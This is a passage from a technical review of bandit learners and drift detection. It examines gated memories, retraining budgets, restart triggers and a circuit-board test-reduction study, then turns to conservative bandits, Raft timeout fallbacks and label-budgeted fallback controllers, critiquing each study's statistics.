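| --- | --- | --- |
| Long memory only | 0.0494 | 0.2157 |
| Both memories, no gate | 0.0540 | 0.1414 |
| e-ATS | 0.0390 | 0.1530 |
| GLR gate, practical threshold | 0.0392 | 0.1529 |
| GLR gate, proven threshold | 0.0418 | 0.1750 |

The gate cut regret by 28% in the registered suite but raised it by 8% in the replay suite. The number of actions explains part of this difference. In the registered suite, the gate helped most with 64 actions and raised regret slightly with only four. With more actions, there are more noisy short-memory estimates, so one is more likely to look too good. But the gate also raised regret with 32 actions in the replay suite, so the number of actions can't be the whole explanation.

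The two suites also differed in how much the data changed. By the end of a run, e-ATS had given permission to an average of 10% of actions in the registered suite and 38% in the replay suite. Many replay environments kept changing, for instance in cycles of 250 rounds within a run of 2,500. In those environments, long memory was less useful, and waiting for evidence delayed adaptation that was nearly always needed.

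The table's first two rows fit this explanation. The long memory alone did better than the ungated mixture in the registered suite, so protecting it was worthwhile, but it did much worse in the replay suite. However, the registered suite also included rapid switching and continuous drift, and the gate lowered average regret for all nine kinds of change. Gulati and colleagues conclude that their comparison can't separate the effects of delayed adaptation, the short memory itself and the choices that follow.

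The practical GLR threshold did about as well as the e-process in both suites, so the e-process's advantage is its guarantee rather than lower regret. In the replay suite, e-ATS was not among the best policies. Its average rank was 9.7 out of 17, and its regret was 0.153, compared with 0.105 for GLR-klUCB, which uses forced trials, and 0.100 for windowed UCB.

### When false alarms use up a budget

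A false alarm does more harm if the learner can react only a few times. Dasari studied this in *When to Retrain* (August 2026), using prediction models rather than bandits. Each model could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times during a stream of data. The synthetic streams had 10,000 steps, with drift beginning at step 5,000.

Dasari compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining triggered by two kinds of alarm. One alarm went off when the model's error rate over the last 200 predictions exceeded a fixed threshold. The other used ADWIN, a detector that compares older and newer errors within a window of varying length. The table gives average accuracy after the drift began for models that were not updated between retrains.

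| Retraining rule | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Across all the tests with frozen models, not just those with sudden drift, the error threshold used 66–77% of its budget before the drift. When retraining was quick, it used its whole budget, an average of 11.7 retrains, before the drift and had none left for the real change.

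Dasari's threshold of 27% was too close to the usual error rate of 23.8%. Over 200 predictions, chance alone moves that rate by about three percentage points in either direction, so the threshold was only about one standard error above normal. The threshold looked safer in calibration because error rates averaged over whole runs varied by only 1.2 points.

By contrast, ADWIN used too little of its budget (only 30%) under gradual drift, because errors rose too slowly for a clear difference to show between older and newer data.

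The error-threshold rule performed better when retraining was slow. Under sudden drift, its accuracy rose from 49.3% with the shortest of three retraining delays to 71.7% with the longest. The rule couldn't start a new retrain while one was in progress, so it used only 3.7 retrains before the drift and had 4.2 left for afterwards. A minimum wait between reactions might give the same benefit without slow retraining, but Dasari did not test this.

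The design of the streams favors the fixed schedule, which always uses about half its budget after a drift at the midpoint. Under recurring drift, the error threshold did better than the schedule, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the model learned a little from every new example, none of 54 comparisons between rules showed a practically important difference, even against never retraining. However, the models were linear and received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, which made continuous learning unusually easy.

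### When a few well-placed restarts are enough

Balsubramani (2026) tested a restart trigger for bandits in *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time*. The learner keeps a weight for each action and measures how far its weights are from those that fit recent results. A CUSUM test checks for sudden increases in this distance, and an alarm moves the weights back towards equality. The table gives regret over 20,000 rounds on two real data streams, measured against the best single action in each segment.

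| Policy | covtype-drift | elec2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restart trigger | 542 | 495–550 |
| No restarts | 1,564 | 432–449 |
| Windowed UCB | 753 | Below zero |

On covtype-drift, a stream with seven actions, the trigger restarted about 1.5 times per run. A policy with scheduled restarts restarted seven times and had a regret of 2,727. The trigger detected at most 23% of the changes in the real streams, but it almost never restarted when nothing had changed. Its low regret on covtype-drift suggests that most of the changes it missed there had little effect on which action was best.

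On elec2, an electricity stream with two actions, the same trigger did worse than never restarting. Windowed UCB had negative regret, meaning it did better than the best single action in each segment. A learner can do this only by switching actions within a segment, and a few restarts are too slow for that. Windowed UCB also did best on a synthetic stream with frequent, easily detected changes.

Balsubramani concludes that the trigger is useful when changes are rare and harmful to miss, and that a window is enough when changes are frequent. The e-ATS results mostly fit this, since the gate hurt performance in the suite where more actions showed evidence of change. Past data can help a user choose between the two. If a learner with a long memory loses much more than one with a short window, and the best action stays the same for long periods, a strict alarm is a good candidate. If the best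 action changes again before the learner can collect enough evidence for an alarm, continuous forgetting is the better choice.

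## What happened when an instability signal chose between full and reduced factory tests?

Most of the learners described so far respond to an alarm by discarding old results or starting again. In the April 2026 circuit-board study by Haneefa and colleagues, a sign of instability instead pushes the learner towards the safe action, which is the full set of tests, rather than a reduced plan that skips most of the steps.

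The boards come from a large electronics manufacturer, which tests each one in two stages. The Functional Circuit Test checks the board's electrical functions and firmware, and the End-of-Line test checks its complete wireless system before shipment. Haneefa and colleagues used test logs from July to December 2025 for training and logs from January and February 2026 for validation.

| | Functional Circuit Test | End-of-Line test |
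| --- | --- | --- |
| Test steps | 172 | 55 |
| Time for the full plan, per board | 157.62 s | 88.00 s |
| Training boards | 7,618 | 10,633 |
| Defective training boards | 302 (4.0%) | 318 (3.0%) |
| Validation boards | 6,081 | 4,585 |
| Defective validation boards | 868 (14.3%) | 93 (2.0%) |

Between the two periods, the defect rate rose 3.6-fold at the first stage and fell by about a third at the second. The training figures leave out 30 and 98 failed runs that the researchers blamed on the test equipment.

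### Building the reduced plans

The reduced plan had to catch every defective board in the training data in as little time as possible. Haneefa and colleagues built it with a greedy algorithm, which starts with no steps and keeps adding the one that catches the most additional defective boards per second of test time. A 2-second step that catches 10 more defective boards would be added before a 10-second step that catches 30 more. The algorithm stops when there are no defective boards left to catch.

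At the first stage, the reduced plan had 32 steps. It dropped 81% of the steps but cut test time by only 18.78%, from about 158 seconds to 128. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) warns against confusing the share of steps removed with the share of time saved when it discusses a study at the chipmaker NXP, which proposed removing 42–74% of test items for some devices. At the second stage, test time fell by a larger percentage than the number of steps. Only 14 of the 55 steps had any diagnostic value, and the other 41 took up most of the time. The reduced plan takes about 7.4 seconds instead of 88, a saving of 91.57%.

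The first-stage plan may not be the shortest possible. Haneefa and colleagues cite a guarantee that the greedy algorithm achieves at least 63% of the optimum, but that guarantee is for catching as many defects as possible within a fixed time. When a plan has to catch all 302 defective boards, the standard guarantee is only that the greedy plan will be at most about 6.3 times as long as the shortest one. The second stage doesn't depend on either guarantee, because the researchers checked all 16,384 combinations of the 14 useful steps.

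The factory could save more time if it tolerated some missed defects. Based on the fitted curve for the first stage, missing 1% of the defective training boards would raise the time saving to about 36%, and missing 10% would raise it to about 71%. These figures and the promise of zero escapes apply only to the kinds of defect that occurred in the second half of 2025.

### The rewards and the trigger

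The learner uses Thompson sampling to choose a plan for each board. It starts with a Beta(5, 1) distribution for the full plan and a Beta(1, 1) distribution for the reduced plan, which gives the full plan a five-in-six chance of being picked for the first board. After that, it learns from these rewards:

| Plan and result | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Full plan, any result | 0 |
| Reduced plan, board has no defect | 1 |
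| Reduced plan catches a defect | 0.5 |
| Reduced plan misses a defect | −κ |

The full plan earns nothing even when it catches a defect, so these rewards strongly favour the reduced plan. On the first-stage validation boards, the reduced plan would have earned an average of 0.92 − 0.018κ per board, where κ is the penalty for an escape. The full plan's zero would be better only if κ were above about 51, or above about 570 at the second stage. Haneefa and colleagues don't report the value they used. Unless it was very large, the rewards alone would have kept the learner on the reduced plan while defects escaped.

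The return to full testing therefore depends mainly on a separate trigger. Before each choice, the learner calculates ρ, the share of recent boards that passed. If ρ is below a threshold τ of 0.93, the full plan's score becomes

random draw + β(0.93 − ρ),

where β sets how strongly the learner reacts. The reduced plan's score is just its own random draw.

Both draws lie between 0 and 1. Once the addition reaches 1, the reduced plan can't win, so the full plan is certain when

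ρ ≤ 0.93 − 1/β.

This limit is 0.83 for β = 10, 0.91 for β = 50 and 0.92 for β = 100. The study's graphs show the pass rate over the last 50 boards at the first stage and the last 100 at the second. If the learner used the same windows, the additions at the first stage were:

| Passes in the last 50 boards | ρ | Addition, β = 10 | Addition, β = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47 or more | 0.94 or more | 0 | 0 |
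| 46 | 0.92 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 45 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 43 | 0.86 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 41 | 0.82 | 1.1 | 5.5 |

With β = 50, one more failure can move the learner from no reaction to an even choice between the full and reduced plans, and a second makes the full plan certain. With β = 10, the same shift takes about six failures. At the second stage, the highest possible pass rate below the threshold is 92 in 100. With β = 100, that rate already adds 1, so the learner runs full tests whenever ρ is below τ.

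Unlike a restart, the trigger doesn't erase anything, so the learner can go back to the reduced plan as soon as the pass rate recovers. In the first-stage training data, the share of boards on the reduced plan rose to about 95% within the first 500 boards, fell to nearly 35% during an unstable period around boards 2,950 to 3,400, and then recovered.

### Results on the 2026 boards

The table shows the validation results, which come from a replay of boards that had already gone through the full plan.

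| Stage and policy | Boards on the reduced plan | Test time saved | Escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage, always reduced | 100% | 20.45% | 110 |
| First stage, β = 10 | 16.1% | 3.30% | 8 |
| First stage, β = 50 | 2.4% | 0.49% | 0 |
| Second stage, always reduced | 100% | 91.57% | 8 |
| Second stage, β = 10 | 98.2% | 89.95% | 1 |
| Second stage, β = 50 | 97.6% | 89.35% | 1 |
| Second stage, β = 100 | 95.2% | 87.17% | 0 |

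The fixed reduced plan caught every defect in the training data but missed 13% of the defective boards at the first stage in 2026 and 9% at the second. The adaptive policy missed none at either stage, but it saved far less testing time at the first. It saved 1.3 of the roughly 266 hours needed to fully test the first-stage validation boards, and about 98 of 112 hours at the second stage.

Giving more boards the full plan should reduce escapes even if the learner picks those boards at random. At the first stage, sending a random 16.1% of boards through the reduced plan would have let about 18 defects escape, compared with 8 for the policy with β = 10, so the signal's timing roughly halved the number. With β = 50, randomly choosing as many boards for the reduced plan as the policy did would have let 2.6 defects escape on average and none about 7% of the time, so the zero escapes in the table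 are only weak evidence of good timing.

The second-stage results are more impressive. With β = 10, only about 83 boards got the full plan, but those boards had 7 of the 8 defects that the reduced plan would have missed. A random sample of 83 boards would usually have had none of the eight.

However, the printed formula for ρ is another possible explanation. It divides the number of passes by the full window length even at the start of a run, before the window is full. After 60 boards without a failure, a window of 100 would give a pass rate of 60%. With β = 10, this would force full tests on about the first 83 boards, and 83 boards did get full tests. The match may be a coincidence, and the code may differ from the formula. If the code follows the formula, seven of the eight defects may have been caught because they came early, not because the signal detected a problem.

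The formula also counts the board that the learner is about to test, whose result isn't known yet. In a replay that result is available, so a defective board could help trigger its own full test. The effect would be largest at the second stage with β = 100, where one extra failure can add a full point to the score. This too may only be a notation error.

Haneefa and colleagues ran Thompson sampling, UCB and epsilon-greedy on the training boards, and all three had zero escapes at both stages. Escapes were impossible because the reduced plan was designed to catch every defective board in that data, so this result is little evidence of safety. The runs do show how much of the time saving is lost by switching between plans in the conditions for which the reduced plan was built. Thompson sampling saved 17.61% of test time at the first stage and 83.77% at the second, compared with 18.78% and 91.57%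 for always using the reduced plan. UCB saved slightly less than Thompson sampling, and epsilon-greedy saved the least.

### Why only one stage kept its savings

The first stage lost its savings because its pass rate never recovered. With 14.3% of boards defective, the rate averaged about 86%. Haneefa and colleagues report that it moved between 60% and 92% throughout the validation period, so the trigger was always on. With β = 50, the learner had a real chance of choosing the reduced plan only when exactly 46 of the last 50 boards had passed, which explains why it did so for only 2.4% of boards.

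At the second stage, 2% of boards were defective, so the average pass rate was probably about 98%, or a little lower if equipment failures also counted. Only 4.8% of boards got a full test. With β = 100 and a window of 100, every value below the threshold forces a full test, so the rate was below the threshold for at most 4.8% of boards, although Haneefa and colleagues describe it as fluctuating around the threshold.

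The reduced plan also saved far more time per use at the second stage, where it cut test time by 92%, compared with 20% at the first stage. Even if the first-stage learner had used the reduced plan for 95% of boards, it would have cut that stage's test time by only about 19%.

Neither difference depends directly on how many defects the reduced plan was missing. The pass rate counts every failure, and the reduced plan alone would have caught 758 of the 868 defective boards at the first stage. If the defect rate had risen only because of the other 110, the average pass rate would have been about 94%, just above the threshold, and the trigger would have been on about a third of the time. The trigger worked as well as it did because defects that the reduced plan missed arrived together with many that it caught.

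If the reduced plan had been able to catch all the new defects, the trigger would still have removed nearly all the savings without preventing any escapes. A fixed threshold also can't adjust to a lasting change. If the defect rate stays at 14%, the learner will keep running full tests until someone fixes the production problem, moves the threshold or builds a new reduced plan.

### Would a simpler rule have done as well?

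The validation runs compare Thompson sampling only with always using the full plan and always using the reduced one. They don't include UCB, epsilon-greedy, or a fixed rule such as "run full tests whenever the pass rate is below 93%".

The published results allow a rough estimate of what this rule would have done. At the first stage, where the pass rate was always below 93%, it would have fully tested every board, with no escapes and no savings. Thompson sampling with β = 50 also had no escapes and saved 0.49%. At the second stage, Thompson sampling with β = 100 fully tested every board that the rule would have, plus any it picked at random. The rule would therefore have saved at least the 87.17% that Thompson sampling saved. It would probably have had no escapes either, though one of the random full tests might have caught a defect that the rule would have missed. On this evidence, the bandit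 added very little to what the signal could achieve alone.

Factories have used rules of this kind for more than 80 years. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, reviews a family that began with a plan by Harold Dodge in 1943. Under Dodge's plan, inspectors check every item until i in a row are good. They then check only a fraction f of items, and go back to checking all of them as soon as they find a defect. If a share p of items is defective, independently of one another, the share that gets inspected is

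f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

Suppose the factory used Dodge's rule, with i = 50 and f = 1/10, to decide which boards get the full plan, and counted only failures on fully tested boards. It would fully test 46% of boards at a defect rate of 4%, 24% at the second stage's validation rate, and 99.6% at the first stage's. This untuned version would save less at the second stage than Thompson sampling did, but like Thompson sampling, it would fully test a much larger share of boards at the first stage than at the second.

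Later versions of Dodge's plan react less to isolated defects. In one, inspectors return to full inspection only if they find a second defect within the next k sampled items. *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard, also restores full inspection when production has stopped for more than three operating days or conditions are no longer stable. Unlike a trigger based on the pass rate, these two triggers can restore full inspection before any board has failed.

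The known worst case for Dodge's plan is a process that makes only good items during full inspection and only defective ones during sampling. Each cycle then averages 1/f + i items, of which 1/f − 1 are defects that escape. With f = 1/10 and i = 50, that is 9 in 60, or 15%. Keeping this worst case within the factory's limit of 8.5 escapes per 100,000 boards would require a run of about 106,000 good boards before each sampling phase. A real process is unlikely to behave this way, but the calculation shows that a switching rule can guarantee little without assumptions about how defects arrive. *Between Spark and Silicon* says the case for accepting adaptive screening must cover worst-case escapes, as well as drift and rare defects. The circuit-board study tests one episode of drift at each stage and gives no worst-case figure.

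### What zero escapes can and cannot establish

At each stage, only the largest β that the researchers tried gave zero escapes on the validation boards. They tried two values at the first stage and three at the second. Every value gave zero escapes on the training data, so that data could not have guided the choice. A factory that chose β = 50 for both stages in December would have had one escape by the end of February, and one that chose β = 10 would have had nine. A fair test of the chosen settings would need a third period of data. Thompson sampling is also random, so another run on the same boards could give different numbers, but the researchers report no spread between runs.

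The threshold of 0.93 is close to the first stage's normal pass rate of 0.96. With a 4% defect rate, a window of 50 contains two failures on average, and four are enough to push ρ below the threshold. This happens by chance about 14% of the time. The standard error of the pass rate is about 2.8 percentage points, so the threshold is only 1.1 standard errors below the normal rate. Conventional control charts for defect rates, as in SAS's *PCHART Statement*, place their limits three standard errors from the average by default. That rule would raise an alarm here at seven or more failures, which chance alone produces about 0.4% of the time.

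These false alarms do fairly little harm, because each one only means that some boards get tests they didn't need. Even if every alarm led to full testing, the first stage would lose about 14% of its 18.78% saving, or 2.6 percentage points. False alarms should be much rarer at the second stage, because with a 3% defect rate and a window of 100, ρ falls below the threshold by chance only about 1% of the time.

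The number of boards is a more serious limitation. When an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This "rule of three" is common in medicine, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it because observing no side effects doesn't prove that a treatment has none. For 6,081 boards without an escape, the upper bound is 4.9 escapes per 10,000 boards, which is above the factory's maximum of 0.85 per 10,000.

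A policy with an escape rate exactly at the factory's limit would have had no escapes in 6,081 boards about 60% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, the factory would need about 35,000 boards without an escape, nearly six times as many. At the second stage, with 4,585 boards, the 95% upper confidence limit on the escape rate is 6.5 per 10,000. The evidence is even weaker when defects come in batches, because several boards with the same fault are closer to one observation than to several.

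The policies that did have escapes had rates well above the factory's limit. With β = 10, the first stage had 13 escapes per 10,000 boards, about 15 times the limit. A single escape at the second stage corresponds to 2.2 per 10,000, but one event is too few to estimate a rate.

Haneefa and colleagues state the limit as escapes per board but compare it with the share of defective boards that escape. The second measure is stricter, since most boards have no defect. With no escapes among 868 defective boards, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.35% on that share, roughly 40 times the limit.

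In this study, an escape is a defect that the full plan catches and the reduced plan misses. Defects that get past both plans don't appear in the data. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that chip makers lack accurate ways to estimate how many defective chips pass their tests. If the same is true of circuit boards, zero escapes means that the adaptive policy did as well as full testing, but faulty boards could still reach customers.

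### In what sense is the full plan exploration?

An alarm often leads a bandit learner to try all its actions again. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for "restless" bandits, in which actions keep changing even while nobody takes them. Like DAL, its learner resets after an alarm and makes forced trials of every action, but these trials become rarer until the next alarm. With two actions and an exploration parameter of 1, sessions of forced trials begin in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on after the alarm.

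In the factory, this schedule would send boards through the reduced plan just when that plan was least reliable. The instability signal instead restricts the learner to the full plan, which also protects against escapes. This is "instability-triggered exploration" in the sense that a warning makes the learner collect more information about each board. The full plan includes every step of the reduced plan, so a fully tested board shows what both plans would have found, while a board on the reduced plan shows only the results of that plan's steps.

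Control theorists call this double role dual control, in which an action both regulates a system and produces information about it, as *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) explains. Some changes affect only actions the current policy doesn't take, so the policy's own data can't reveal them. One solution in the paper for such changes is to try other actions on a random sample of units for a fixed period. A factory could do the same by sending a few random boards through the full plan while production looks stable.

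*The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) analyses a more extreme version of the problem, known as apple tasting, in which a "revealing" action shows the losses of both actions and a "blind" action shows nothing. Its learner normally takes the blind action, but in every round it has a fixed chance of starting a probe. During a probe it takes the revealing action, and continues as long as that action has had the lower total loss since the probe began. The same idea would fit the factory, although the reduced plan isn't completely blind. Full tests would start at random, even if the pass rate gave no warning, and continue only while they were worth their cost.

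Haneefa and colleagues compare the full plan to the trusted baseline in conservative bandits, which must stay close to that baseline's performance, although their own trigger does not guarantee this. They suggest starting in "shadow mode", in which the learner recommends a plan for each board but engineers decide which one to run. They acknowledge that the study covers a single factory and that one reward number may underweight rare but serious escapes.

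The learner makes little use of the full plan's results. The full plan's reward is always zero, so its results affect later choices only through the pass rate, and the steps in the reduced plan never change. At the first stage with β = 50, full tests caught all 110 defects that the reduced plan would have missed, so by the end of February the factory would have had 110 examples of what to add to that plan.

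## Can a learner be held to the performance of a safe action?

The factory's pass-rate trigger puts no limit on how much worse than full testing the learner can do. Conservative bandits have such a limit. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduce them with a fictional company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The existing website is the safe action, with an average reward of μ₀. In every round t, the learner's total expected reward must satisfy

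μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t,

where μ(aₛ) is the average reward of the action taken in round s, and α is the share of reward that the company is willing to lose. The left side minus the right side is the learner's reserve. Each round of the safe action adds αμ₀ to it, and any action that earns less than (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it.

### How the reserve limits exploration

The learner doesn't know the other actions' averages, so it has to estimate its reserve. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, does this pessimistically. It values every pull of an action at that action's lower confidence bound,

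max(0, average reward − √(2 ln(K n³/δ) / n)),

where n is the number of pulls of the action, K is the number of actions other than the safe one, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. In each round, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. It finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound, as ordinary UCB would.
2. It calculates what the pessimistic reserve would be after taking that action.
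3. If the result is zero or more, it takes the action. Otherwise it takes the safe action.

Suppose B, with a known success rate of 60%, is the safe action, A is untried, and α is 20%. The learner then has to average at least 0.48 successes per round. The first ten rounds are:

| Round | Action | Pessimistic reserve afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | B | Rises by 0.12 per round to 0.48 |
| 5 | A | 0 |
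| 6–9 | B | Rises again to 0.48 |
| 10 | A | 0 |

One trial of A uses up four rounds of saving because A's lower bound is still zero, so the learner counts the trial as a certain failure. If A's true rate is 90%, the true reserve after ten rounds is 1.8 successes. With δ at 1%, the lower bound stays at zero for about the first 40 trials of A. If all averages follow their expected values, the learner takes B in about 165 of the first 235 rounds, losing about 50 successes, and then always takes A.

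Wu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds in every round and regret over T rounds is at most of order

√(TKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with T. The first term is the usual regret of UCB, and the second is the price of the constraint. Halving α doubles this price. A simpler method would take only the safe action until the reserve could cover UCB's worst case, but the constraint would then multiply the whole first term by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 8.3 in the example. The extra cost can't be avoided altogether. Wu and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order K/(αμ₀), which applies even if the learner only has to meet the constraint at the end of the run.

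### What a change does to the guarantee

The proof assumes that success rates never change. Suppose the learner has taken A 1,000 times at 90% when A's rate falls to 30%. Its true reserve is then about 440 successes, and each further pull of A reduces it by 0.18. The reserve check first blocks A after about 740 more pulls. Over those pulls, the learner collects about 220 fewer successes than B would have, but it does not break the constraint because its earlier gains cover the losses.

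A longer stable period makes this worse. After 10,000 pulls at 90%, the reserve is about ten times as large, and the learner switches to B on UCB's own estimate, about 14,000 pulls after the fall, before the check takes effect. A limit on the running total may suit a company that has to protect its annual revenue, but it suits a factory less well, since thousands of good boards don't make up for an escape.

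A's fall has a limited effect on the pessimistic estimate. An action's average multiplied by its number of pulls is the total reward it has produced, whatever the rates were at the time. Conservative UCB subtracts a margin for noise from this total, and the margin remains valid when rates change. Only the value it assigns to the next pull is out of date, and this error can push the true reserve below zero by less than one success.

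Forgetting can remove this protection. Suppose A succeeded in 300 of 1,000 pulls, and its success rate then rose to 90%. After 100 more pulls, a learner that multiplied a recent average of 90% by all 1,100 pulls would estimate 990 successes, before applying the margin, when it had collected about 390. A learner can use recent data to choose its actions, but it has to calculate its reserve from the full record.

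A change in the safe action's own reward is harder to handle. If B rises from 60% to 95% while A earns a steady 70%, the learner should average at least 0.76 successes per round. A learner that still uses the old figure for B calculates that each pull of A adds 0.22 to its reserve, when it actually subtracts 0.06. The same error occurs in the factory when a new defect appears that only the full tests catch, because full testing is then worth more than the old data suggest. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), which extends the method to choices that depend on context, assumes that the company knows the safe policy's expected rewards from a large amount of past data, but those data can also become outdated.

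Wu and colleagues also give a version for rewards that can change arbitrarily. It adds up the rewards the learner has received and explores only if the constraint would still hold after a reward of zero in the next round. The constraint then holds however the other actions' rewards change, as long as the safe action's reward is known and constant. The term that the constraint adds to the regret bound grows from order 1/(αμ₀) to order 1/(αμ₀)², or from about 8 to 69 in the example, ignoring other factors. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) also applies the constraint to rewards received and assumes that the safe action's reward is known and constant.

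### Dri-MED and drift in the noise

A more recent algorithm, Dri-MED, combines a safe baseline with changing conditions. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) describes it using the example of farmers who try new treatments over several seasons. Each season, the learner recommends one action to every farmer. The baseline is the control group's policy, which can be a random mix of actions. A violation is any single decision whose average reward is below (1 − ε) times the baseline's, so good decisions can't make up for bad ones as they can in the running total.

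Dri-MED estimates the average rewards with a regression that gives less weight to noisy results and to results from earlier seasons. It then compares a pessimistic estimate of each action with an optimistic estimate of the baseline. It is less likely to choose an action that falls short, and this penalty grows when recent choices seem to have violated the constraint.

The expected number of violations is at most of order d, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of unknown weights in the reward model, so violations don't accumulate in proportion to the number of seasons. But the theorem covers only drift that changes how noisy the results are. Each action's average reward has to stay fixed, and the learner has to know the noise levels. The theorem covers a dry season that makes yields more variable, but not one that makes a seed variety worse on average. It therefore doesn't cover A's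 fall from 90% to 30%. Das and colleagues name the requirement of fixed averages as their main limitation.

They argue that the assumption is natural when the learner measures the difference between a treatment and a control at the same site. A drought that cuts both yields by the same amount leaves that difference unchanged. Measuring the difference would not help with the factory's new defects, which change the difference between the two test plans.

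In simulations with 10 users, 5 actions and 1,000 seasons, Dri-MED's rate of violations fell quickly to zero after initial exploration, under both gradual and periodic changes in noise. The best competitor had about ten times Dri-MED's regret, and all four competitors kept violating the constraint. However, none of the four was designed to respect a baseline or adjust for changing noise, so the comparison can't show how Dri-MED would do against another conservative bandit, or which of its parts produced the gain.

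### Forcing the safe setting after repeated failures

Engineers often use a simpler rule, which returns to the safe action after a few failures in a row. *BALLAST* (Wang, 2025) tests such a rule in Raft, a protocol that lets a group of servers keep identical copies of data. One server acts as leader, and if the others don't hear from it before a timeout expires, they elect a new one. A short timeout lets them replace a failed leader quickly, but on a slow network it can cause needless or failed elections. The group can't accept new data without a leader.

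BALLAST uses a discounted version of UCB to choose among three timeout ranges, of which the longest, 600 to 1,200 milliseconds, is the safe action. After three failed elections in a row, a server has to use the longest range until two elections have succeeded. In 30 simulated runs of 60 seconds on an unreliable network, the results were:

| Policy | Average recovery time | Share of time without writes |
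| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard random timeout | 1,100 ms | 35.9% |
| Fixed conservative timeout | 311 ms | 3.8% |
| BALLAST | 154 ms | 4.2% |
| Thompson sampling with the same fallback | 502 ms | 15.9% |

BALLAST recovered twice as fast as the fixed conservative timeout but was unavailable for about the same share of the time. In the last row, a different learner with the same fallback rule did much worse, so the fallback alone can't explain the result.

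In a separate scenario with repeated network failures, the fallback made elections more reliable but availability slightly worse. When Wang removed it, the rate of failed elections rose by about 23%, but average recovery became 8% faster and time without writes fell by 6%. On real machines in two Amazon data-centre zones, BALLAST showed no clear gain over the standard timeout. Its average recovery took 2,385 milliseconds, compared with 2,306 for the standard timeout, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

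A fallback protects a system only when its safe action works, and that action can also fail. When Wang narrowed each timeout range to one millisecond, servers tended to start elections at the same moment and split the vote. The fixed conservative timeout failed in every election.

### Handing cases over when the risk bound is too high

Counting failures works only if the learner can observe them. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) consider a deployed classifier for which the correct labels arrive late and cost money. Their controller, Drift2Act, isn't a bandit but makes a similar choice. It can let the model continue, with minor repairs if needed, or hand cases to a fallback such as human review while it arranges to retrain the model or restore an older version.

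The decision depends on an upper bound on the model's recent error rate. The controller asks for the correct answers to n cases, picked at random from a window of 1,024, and calculates

U = error rate in the sample + √(ln(π²n² / (6δₜ)) / (2n)),

where δₜ = 6δ/(π²t²) at step t. The total chance that the bound is ever too low is then at most δ, even if the controller decides as it goes along how many answers to request. If U exceeds a limit τ, the controller hands cases over. The experiments used τ = 20% and δ = 5%.

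This certainty requires many labels. Bringing U down to 20% takes about 180 labels at step 1 and about 370 at step 1,000, all showing correct predictions. The controller requests at most 64 labels per step. Even if all 64 showed correct predictions, U would be at least 31%, so the controller could leave the fallback only by pooling labels from several steps.

The bound also lags behind sudden changes because it applies to the average error rate over the window. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 50%, the average doesn't reach 20% until about 341 of the window's 1,024 cases come from after the jump. Answers arrive 50 steps late, which adds to the delay. The margin for uncertainty usually triggers the fallback earlier, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

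Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on tissue scans from different hospitals (Camelyon17), pictures in different styles (DomainNet) and small photographs with artificial drift. A violation is a step at which the error rate exceeds 20% on the cases the model handles.

| Method | Violations, tissue scans | Violations, picture styles | Violations, artificial drift | Cost, tissue scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
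| Alarm without action | 46 | 63 | 52 | 3.2 |
| Constant adaptation | 3 | 6 | 4 | 58.0 |
| Controller without the bound | 7 | 11 | 8 | 18.7 |
| Controller with the bound | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24.6 |

On the tissue scans, the bound removed all seven violations and raised the cost by about a third. With a budget of 1,000 labels instead of 3,000, there were two violations, and recovery took 86 steps instead of 62.

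But these figures don't fit the paper's definitions. Recovery time is the number of steps after a drift until the error rate is back within the limit, so a run without violations should have a recovery time of zero, not 62 steps. Adaptation costs 1 unit per step, so constant adaptation should cost at least 210 on a stream where one method took 210 steps to recover, but the reported total is 58. Lamaakal and colleagues may have averaged or rescaled the numbers without saying so. Until that is clear, the experiments are weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

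### How should a fallback end?

A learner that enters and leaves the fallback at the same threshold can switch back and forth because of noise. It can also leave the fallback too early, after a short run of lucky results. Two common remedies are to set a stricter threshold for leaving than for entering, which engineers call hysteresis, or to stay in the fallback for a minimum time.

Suppose the factory checked its pass rate after every 50 boards, and both test plans showed the same failures. Under the single-threshold rule, the next 50 boards get full tests whenever fewer than 47 have passed. With separate thresholds, full testing starts at the same point but ends only when at least 49 of 50 have passed. If boards fail independently, the two rules compare as follows:

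| True pass rate | Starts of full testing per 10,000 boards, single threshold | Same, separate thresholds | Boards fully tested, single threshold | Same, separate thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2% | 2% |
| 96% | 24 | 21 | 14% | 26% |
| 93% | 50 | 20 | 47% | 79% |
| 86% | 12 | 1 | 93.3% | 99.5% |

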